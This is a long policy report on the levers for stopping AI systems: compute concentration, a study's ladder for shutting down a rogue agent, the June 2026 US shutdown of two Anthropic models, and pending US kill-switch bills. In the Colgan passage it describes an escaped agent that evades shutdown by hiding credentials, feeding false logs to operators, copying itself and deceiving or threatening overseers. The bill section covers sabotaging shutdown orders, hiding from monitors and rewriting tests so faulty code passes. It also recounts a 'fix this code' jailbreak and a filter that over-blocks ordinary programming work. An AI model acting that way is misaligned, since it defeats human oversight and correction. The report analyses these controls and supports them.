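Frontier developers used much less than that. Epoch AI measures computing power as the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's AI laboratory 0.6 million. These are uncertain estimates, and DeepMind's true figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million.

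The five frontier developers together probably used less than half of the AI computing power in operation. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and other uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Shutting down only the frontier developers' share would probably leave more than half of the world's AI computing power running, and a developer with money could try to rent it.

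The hardware is also concentrated geographically. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. That count includes data centres of every kind, so the location of AI chips is a better guide. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

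The American share is growing, and *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but its chips are weaker on average. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest.

If the American government could close every data centre on its territory, it could shut down nearly three quarters of the world's AI computing power. That would disrupt every leading American developer, but it might not stop a particular system, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The model could keep running in a smaller building that nobody was monitoring, in the United States or abroad.

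### Cutting the network and the power

If the operator of a building will not switch off an AI system, others could isolate the building or cut its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Brown University political scientist Jeff Colgan, examines whether US authorities could do this in time. It considers only systems that have escaped human control. It leaves out human misuse of AI and ordinary breakdowns, because in those cases the authorities can order an owner to act.

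The paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise response and the costliest.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company deploying the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud company | The agent has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
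| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on computers the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, building operators | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
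| 6. Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the agent uses computers outside the United States |

The first two steps already show signs of trouble. Colgan and colleagues note that agents in tests may have been able to get around monitoring, and that some have acquired and used credentials their operators did not know about.

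The authorities would need to use the grid only if the earlier steps had failed, and the paper gives four ways this could happen. The developer might be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons. It might be unable to act because the system is operating on its own. The system might have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. All four are unlikely to happen together by accident, but a capable AI system could try to bring them about by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people in charge.

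The paper describes an invented case in which a medium-sized firm licenses a closed frontier model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased machines in a colocation data centre, which many companies share. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware, so the developer cannot shut the agent down.

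Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account, and no complete list of them exists, so nobody can revoke them all. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the people defending against it. It also feeds the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

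Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose an agent for this story that is only moderately capable and runs on hardware that investigators could identify. Officials would probably try to follow the law in such a case, whereas they might quickly disregard legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation.

*Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (Heatmap, 2026) concludes that if an AI system had to be stopped by cutting its electricity, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". It explains that grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computing facility that endangers people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. They might eventually get an order, but by then the AI system could have copied itself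 elsewhere.

Even a lawful order to stop an AI system might not work. The paper identifies five possible reasons, including the difficulty of finding the building, the number of institutions involved, and backup power. In two recent events, data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on their own supplies. The US government relied on this ability in July, when the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to switch to their generators and leave grid power for residents' air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

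A site that runs on generators still depends on people to deliver fuel. An authority that controlled the roads could eventually shut the site down by stopping the tankers. This could be useful in a siege, but would be much too slow against an agent that was copying itself.

Forcing a network disconnection would leave the system running but could prevent it from acting on the outside world. Someone would have to find every connection to the building and contact each private company that controls one. If the system had already spread, the authorities would have to disrupt much of the internet. Michael Vermeer, who examined technical options against a rogue AI that had spread worldwide, concludes that such a shutdown would severely disrupt essential services. He thinks it would probably also be incomplete, because the internet has so many alternative routes.

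The Brown paper's finding covers only American law and does not apply to an operator who is willing to switch off their own building. The paper also acknowledges that some agents seem able to move to almost any device, and that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself before an order arrives. Better law could help with slower agents. The paper criticizes current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

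### Chips and the machines that make them

Fewer parties hold levers further up the supply chain, but their levers work more slowly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest. Stanford HAI reports that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC also does the advanced packaging that joins the processors to their memory, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. TSMC in turn depends on ASML, which MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists as the sole supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

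A refusal by TSMC to supply chips would be hard to get around. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that American AI companies already cannot get enough chips. Huawei is the main producer outside this system. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Export controls are partly responsible for Huawei's low output, though chip smugglers have partly evaded them.

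Withholding new chips would slow the growth of AI computing power within months. The world's total has been doubling about every seven months, so if deliveries stopped completely, seven months later developers would have about half the computing power they would have had if the trend had continued. The effect could be delayed by up to about three months, because chips already delivered can take that long to install.

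Under a chip embargo, frontier developers could keep growing for longer than the industry as a whole, because they could buy computing power from other users. OpenAI and Anthropic together had roughly 15 to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's had been growing about fourfold a year. With no new chips, the two companies could in theory have kept up that pace for a little over a year before they were using every AI chip in the world. In practice, other users would have outbid them or refused to sell long before that. But an embargo meant to restrain frontier developers might at first mostly hurt other users.

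If the holders waited a year to begin an embargo, they would leave developers with far more installed computing power than if they began it today. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You).

In 2024 CNAS suggested building chips that work only with valid authorisation, under what it called an operating licence. Whoever issued the licences could stop installed chips as well as withhold new ones, which would make control over chips a much faster way to stop AI systems. The issuer would be closer to a custodian than anyone in the present supply chain. Scribner reports that versions of the technology already exist, but that CNAS thinks they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. The countries with access to advanced chips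 would also have to agree to put the mechanism in every advanced chip, and the plan would not affect chips sold without it.

### Models that nobody can recall

All levers over a particular model become weaker once its developer publishes the weights. The developer can delete the original file, but this prevents only new downloads from that source. The developer may not know who has copies, and those people can share them or alter them to remove safeguards. Releasing a new version with better safeguards does not help either, because nobody has to install it.

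Maldonado argues in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that a legal power to switch off AI can apply fully only to closed models that a company hosts. The company can repair these models, restrict them or withdraw access to them. For open-weight models, she thinks the most useful time to intervene is before publication.

People still have leverage over the hardware, because the largest open-weight models need expensive servers that few people own. According to Epoch AI, the big cloud companies all offer open-weight models to their customers. They could stop doing so, and they could close the accounts of customers who ran a dangerous model on rented machines, if they knew about it. But a customer could hide the model by renaming it, and checking what every customer runs would be intrusive and difficult.

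This leverage would do more to limit how many copies of a model can run at once than to eliminate the model. Such a limit is useful against a model that needs a million chips to do serious damage, which is fairly easy to stop because few organisations have that many. It is much harder to stop a model that can do the same damage from one server, since closing every large data centre in the world would not be enough.

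Technical progress is making the second case more likely. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open-weight model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). A model of that size can run on a single server. The two models may still differ in overall capability, but the amount of hardware needed for a given ability is falling.

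In May 2026, Epoch AI described open-weight models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, as not too far behind the best closed models in quality. If a closed model turned out to be dangerous, its developer might be able to withdraw it, but an open-weight model with similar abilities could follow before long. Any company that owns such a model can decide alone to publish it, and no other lever holder can reverse that decision.

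## What did the US shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026 show?

On 12 June 2026 the US government made Anthropic switch off its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The models were offline less than five hours after the official letter arrived. The government had never before forced a frontier model off the market, so this is the best evidence so far of how a state can use its leverage over AI. The evidence is limited, though, because the order applied to a single American company, which obeyed it.

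### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the government were already in court over an earlier dispute. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models, and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". This label lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because its products might expose the armed forces to spying or sabotage. No American business had received the label before, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

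Anthropic was using leverage of its own by withholding its models from certain uses, which the Pentagon treated as a danger. Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one version as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record justifying its actions "slim".

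In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other version by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If the ruling stands and a developer attaches conditions to its models, its own government may treat those conditions as a threat.

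### From release to shutdown

Mythos models are unusually good at finding unknown weaknesses in software and combining them into working attacks. Anthropic considered them too dangerous for the public, so in April it started Project Glasswing, which gave the first one only to selected companies to repair their own systems. The government later approved a list of 111 more organisations. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

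On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners and released Fable 5, which had much stronger ones, to the public. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government several times that the release was coming, and that the government had not objected.

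Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did that day, and said he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, called a meeting of senior White House officials, according to The Decoder.

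Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and rented computers to the company, but also competed with it. Amazon may not have volunteered the information. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon could also have withdrawn some of the computers it rented to Anthropic, but Jassy's phone call probably achieved more than that would have.

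The two sides describe the next day differently. Officials say they spent hours on Friday asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. The letter required the company to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

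Within a single day, Anthropic refused a request from senior officials and then obeyed an order from one of them. It still thought the government was wrong about the flaw, but refusing would now break the law, at least as the Commerce Department read it.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June the Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Lutnick gave the conditions in a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. The department could reimpose the restrictions.

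Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's part of the deal. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's output. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also wrongly blocks ordinary programming requests more often than before. Anthropic also promised the government early access to test future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help with the testing.

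### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's case on social media, saying that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he described the flaw as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but the outlet could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

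Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the faults in it. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, broadly agreed. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes the experiment she assessed. The researchers took open-source code with known weaknesses, added code with deliberate flaws, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. When Fable 5 refused, they asked it to "fix this code", which bypassed the refusal.

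The request was hard to block because defenders make the same one every day. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers had only got the model to answer requests of this probably harmless kind.

Fable 5 did produce code showing how to exploit one of the weaknesses, but Anthropic later found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

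The flaw that Amazon found was probably not dangerous, although most of the public evidence that it was minor comes from Anthropic or from an expert Anthropic chose. The government still has the weaker case, because it published no technical finding and put no controls on the other models that could do the same things.

Officials had better grounds for a more general worry. Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities, and it had just given hundreds of millions of people access to a model whose unrestricted form it would not sell to the public. An official told Axios that models at the level of Mythos would have to wait until the government's own security systems were ready. That would have been a reason to delay Fable 5 whether or not Amazon had found anything, but it does not fit well with the government's silence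 before the release.

### Was using the model an export?

The Commerce Department had no law about dangerous AI models to apply, so it used export rules. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can confidentially notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. The bureau had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

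Lutnick's letter applied to foreign nationals inside the United States through the doctrine of deemed exports. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Giving a French engineer in San Francisco access to Fable 5 would therefore count as an export to France.

The main objection is that a user of Fable 5 may not receive any technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the user sends a question and gets an answer. The bureau's rules treat cloud computing as a service outside export control, and they do not count potential access to a technology as a release of it. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have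 been necessary if those controls already covered it.

The government could reply that people can copy a model's abilities through its answers. In distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the essay cites a close precedent from ordinary software that doesn't support this reply. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code, which people write and read, from the version that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover that version.

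The provisions Lutnick cited also didn't fit the order well. One deals with military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered citizens of every foreign country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It is closer to the order's purpose but still requires an export. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground".

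The first legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers. It sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. Legion argued that no statute gave the department this power. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had relied on that doctrine in February when it struck down Trump's emergency tariffs.

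No court ruled on these arguments, because Legion dropped the suit after the controls ended. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer complained that an agency had been able to cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The department could still send another such letter, and the company that received it would not know whether it had to obey.

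Doubtful legal authority can be enough for an emergency stop, because the stop may end before a court rules on it. The export order lasted 18 days, while the appeals court took more than six months to decide the Pentagon case. General restraint would give developers years to challenge it and a strong reason to do so. Critics of the shutdown mostly want Congress to write a proper statute, and Anthropic has asked for one too.

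### What the order left running

The government faced almost none of the difficulties that Colgan and colleagues expect with a rogue AI system. Officials knew which models they wanted to stop and who ran them. Anthropic hosted both models itself or through partner cloud companies, and neither model was trying to escape. Anthropic also had reasons to stay on good terms with the government. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale.

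Lutnick's letter restricted only access to two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic kept their weights, and its older models stayed available to everyone. The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models, which must have slowed some of the company's research, but it set no limit on training new ones. AI development could have continued under such an order indefinitely.

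American users lost access only because Anthropic could not tell who they were. Export law gave the department power over foreigners, so a developer that checked its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans under the same order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials knew Anthropic could not identify its American users and wanted the model withdrawn from everyone. Once companies start checking citizenship, anyone who hopes to restrain American AI development with export controls would need a different instrument.

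Other developers received no such order, but it seems to have affected some of them. An administration official told Axios that rival models were below Mythos's level, and that any model reaching that level would have to go through the government first. On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". This part of the episode comes closest to general restraint, because the government influenced a second company without sending it a letter. But that influence was again over who could use a model, not whether to build one.

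It had no such influence in China. Around the time of the shutdown, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released new open-weight models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that these releases show how quickly others could fill the gap, though they don't prove that the Chinese models equal Mythos.

### Reckless, or a last resort?

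More than 80 security experts, led by Alex Stamos, called the shutdown reckless. They argued that similar abilities already existed elsewhere, so the order took tools away from defenders while attackers could still use others. Krikorian's colleagues had used early access to a Mythos model to fix 271 faults in a single release of Firefox. He reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview, the April version, did so in three. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, and Mythos 5 may have been stronger than Mythos Preview, but the results make it unlikely that only Anthropic's models had abilities worth banning.

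Critics also objected to how the government reached its decision. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that made government testing of new frontier models voluntary and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Martijn Rasser, a former executive at two AI start-ups, objects that a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary prompted the shutdown. Nobody independent had checked the competitor's claim, and the government gave no public reasons. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, adds that singling out a company the administration already disliked discredits export controls as a security tool.

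Anthropic's history with the Pentagon makes that suspicion hard to dismiss. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. But Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected, and Jassy's call and the National Security Agency's earlier lobbying suggest that some of those involved were worried about the model itself.

Officials defended the order as a last resort. Amazon, which knew the model well, had warned them about it, and they had asked Anthropic to act. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the flaw instead of dismissing it. This defense has some merit. The rule OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face break-in makes pausing the default. By that standard, pausing Fable 5 for a few days while somebody tested Amazon's claim would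 have been reasonable, even though the claim turned out to be weak.

The order's duration is harder to defend. Anthropic identified other models with the same abilities on the first evening, and the government could have checked this within days. Access took almost three weeks to return, and most of the conditions for lifting the controls concerned Anthropic's future cooperation, not the flaw. Lutnick wrote afterwards that the two weeks of talks had been about ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The government had turned an emergency stop into a way of bargaining with a developer. A government may find that useful for restraining AI, but it could equally use it to punish a critic.

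The shutdown prompted foreign politicians to comment on their countries' reliance on American AI. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals in his country had been using Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days when it was shut down. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can cut it off. He and several others called for Europe to have its own models and data centres. If European governments build them, a future American order will stop a smaller share of the world's AI.

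## Who has the legal power to order an AI system stopped?

By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law for stopping dangerous AI systems, which is why the Commerce Department used export rules against Anthropic in June. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted AI law, which covers intimate images posted without consent. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for when to use it. Several bills would set a standard, but they differ on which official should decide and what has to happen first, and only some would let anyone stop a model's development as well as its sale.

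### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, came before the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their systems, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto the order.

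The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It would cover a company that offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue threshold could leave out every new model. Claude Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the government forced it offline, so it had earned nothing the year before. A court might decide that revenue from a company's older models counts too, and the Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could close the gap then.

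The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
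- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing.

The power can be used only after an incident has happened, but that need not be too late, because three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. Only for the second kind would people have to die or lose a great deal of money first. The fourth kind is so broad that it might cover a programming agent that, against its operator's wishes, rewrites a test to make faulty code pass. A Secretary who wanted to act early could probably find grounds to do so.

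Finding out in time would be harder. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and an agent copying itself could do a great deal in that time. By comparison, OpenAI's new internal rule gives its engineers 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause a run. In an incident of the third kind, the system has also, by definition, tried to conceal what happened.

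When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary must consider a graduated scheme for responding to evidence of a credible risk of an incident. The steps range from slowing a system down, to disabling one of its abilities, to shutting it off or moving its users to an earlier version. But this part of the bill covers what companies must be technically able to do. The Secretary can still give orders only after an incident has occurred.

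### Appeals and penalties

A company that received an order would have to obey it even while challenging it. It could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but the petition would fail automatically if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. In the meantime, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The government would then check compliance, by inspecting the site if necessary.

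This procedure is much clearer than the one Anthropic faced in June, when no statute specified what the government had to prove. But the bill has a serious omission, because it sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting it. The June restrictions outlasted the argument over the flaw because officials used them to bargain over Anthropic's future conduct. Officials could try that again under this bill, although a court could enforce the requirement that an order be proportionate to the incident.

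Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $20 million is about two weeks' revenue. The leading developers could afford it. At the maximum rate, a year of defiance would cost Anthropic about $7.3 billion, roughly half of what it may pay each year to rent xAI's data centres. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would probably worry a company more than the fine.

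### Cases the bill would miss

The bill might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, although reports link the two and Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, presents the bill as Congress's reply. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems on offer to others. The bill may fit the incident poorly because it was written before the break-in became public. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and a week before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

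A government lawyer could still argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the models escaped. The bill defines red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its faults, as testing in a controlled environment, and an environment is no longer controlled once a model has broken out of it. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and the requirement that the system be on offer to customers would still have to be met.

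The bill is an even worse fit for the hypothetical case that Colgan and colleagues use to test the power grid, in which a medium-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it and loses control of the resulting agent. The firm would probably earn far less than $500 million from the system, so the Secretary could not give it an order. The developer earns enough but cannot switch the agent off. The bill gives the Secretary no power over the data centre where the agent runs, or over the network carriers and the utility that serve it. Feldgoise and colleagues stress that a shutdown order has to reach whoever can shut the system down, but an order under this bill can reach only a large company that offers the system for sale.

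Open-weight models also fall outside the bill as written, as Lieu has acknowledged.

### Could it support general restraint?

The Kill Switch Act is designed for emergencies, and only a very aggressive Secretary could use it for anything else. Each order would go to the company involved in a particular incident, and that company's rivals could carry on. The actions listed in the bill, such as ending users' access or stopping a model from running, apply to finished systems. The bill does not mention training, so a company that lost its main product under an order could continue to build the next one.

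The vague fourth kind of incident offers the best legal basis for a wider shutdown. If pursuing an unintended goal is enough to qualify, then every frontier developer has probably had an incident, and the Secretary could in theory order all of them to shut down at once. The courts would probably object that closing an entire industry is disproportionate to such misbehaviour. The orders would still not cover unreleased models or most foreign developers.

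In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it doesn't, he will be better placed to try again, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus and will control the House from January.

### Bills that reach development

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. The Secretary would have to find in writing that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This roughly means a present or impending risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries,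 or $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon, a crime it commits without real human oversight, or an escape from control.

The bill would allow an order to be issued before any incident had occurred. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a new laboratory with no customers would be covered. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The government would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing. The developer could then appeal to the federal district court in Washington, and after that to the appeals court. Fines would be as high as $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

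The warning could come from outside the government. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. If the auditor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. This would be better than relying on a phone call from a competitor's chief executive, but the developer chooses the auditor. The sponsors seem aware of this weakness, since the bill requires a yearly official report on the auditors' independence.

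The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also has a requirement that resembles a licence. Starting a year after the bill became law, large developers would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop or operate a frontier model. But the statement mainly records who the company is, who owns it and whom to contact, and the fine for operating without one is $10,000 a day, which a large developer would hardly notice. The reporting duties are stricter than those in the Kill Switch Act. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in danger.

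The Secretary would find it hard to use this power for general restraint. It covers training, which is a large step in that direction, but the danger must be "imminent". General restraint would have to begin while AI still depended on human labour, when the danger it was meant to prevent might be five or fifty years away. A Secretary could not honestly call such a danger imminent. The time limits would also make restraint hard to sustain. Restraining one model from each of five developers for a year would take about 20 separate findings, and the companies could contest every one.

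The bill has moved slowly. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models in response to the Hugging Face incident. By late November, the sponsors had described a revised version but had not published its text.

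Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under that draft, the government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first and a judge review the decision afterwards. Requiring court approval first would protect developers from orders like the one Anthropic received in June, but it would also delay action in a real emergency. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

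Two bills would place general limits on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced one that would ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and temporarily pause advanced AI development. An earlier bill, described in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), would halt the building or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that ensures safety. It covers sites used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has high-performance servers or liquid cooling.

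The moratorium would last until Congress acted to end it, so no official would have to recognise a danger first. It would leave existing data centres running, so developers could keep training models on the computers they already had, and it would not stop them from building abroad. The Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers* judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber because Republicans controlled both. They will lose the House in January, but many Democrats may not want a moratorium either, and the president could veto one.

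### Powers outside the United States

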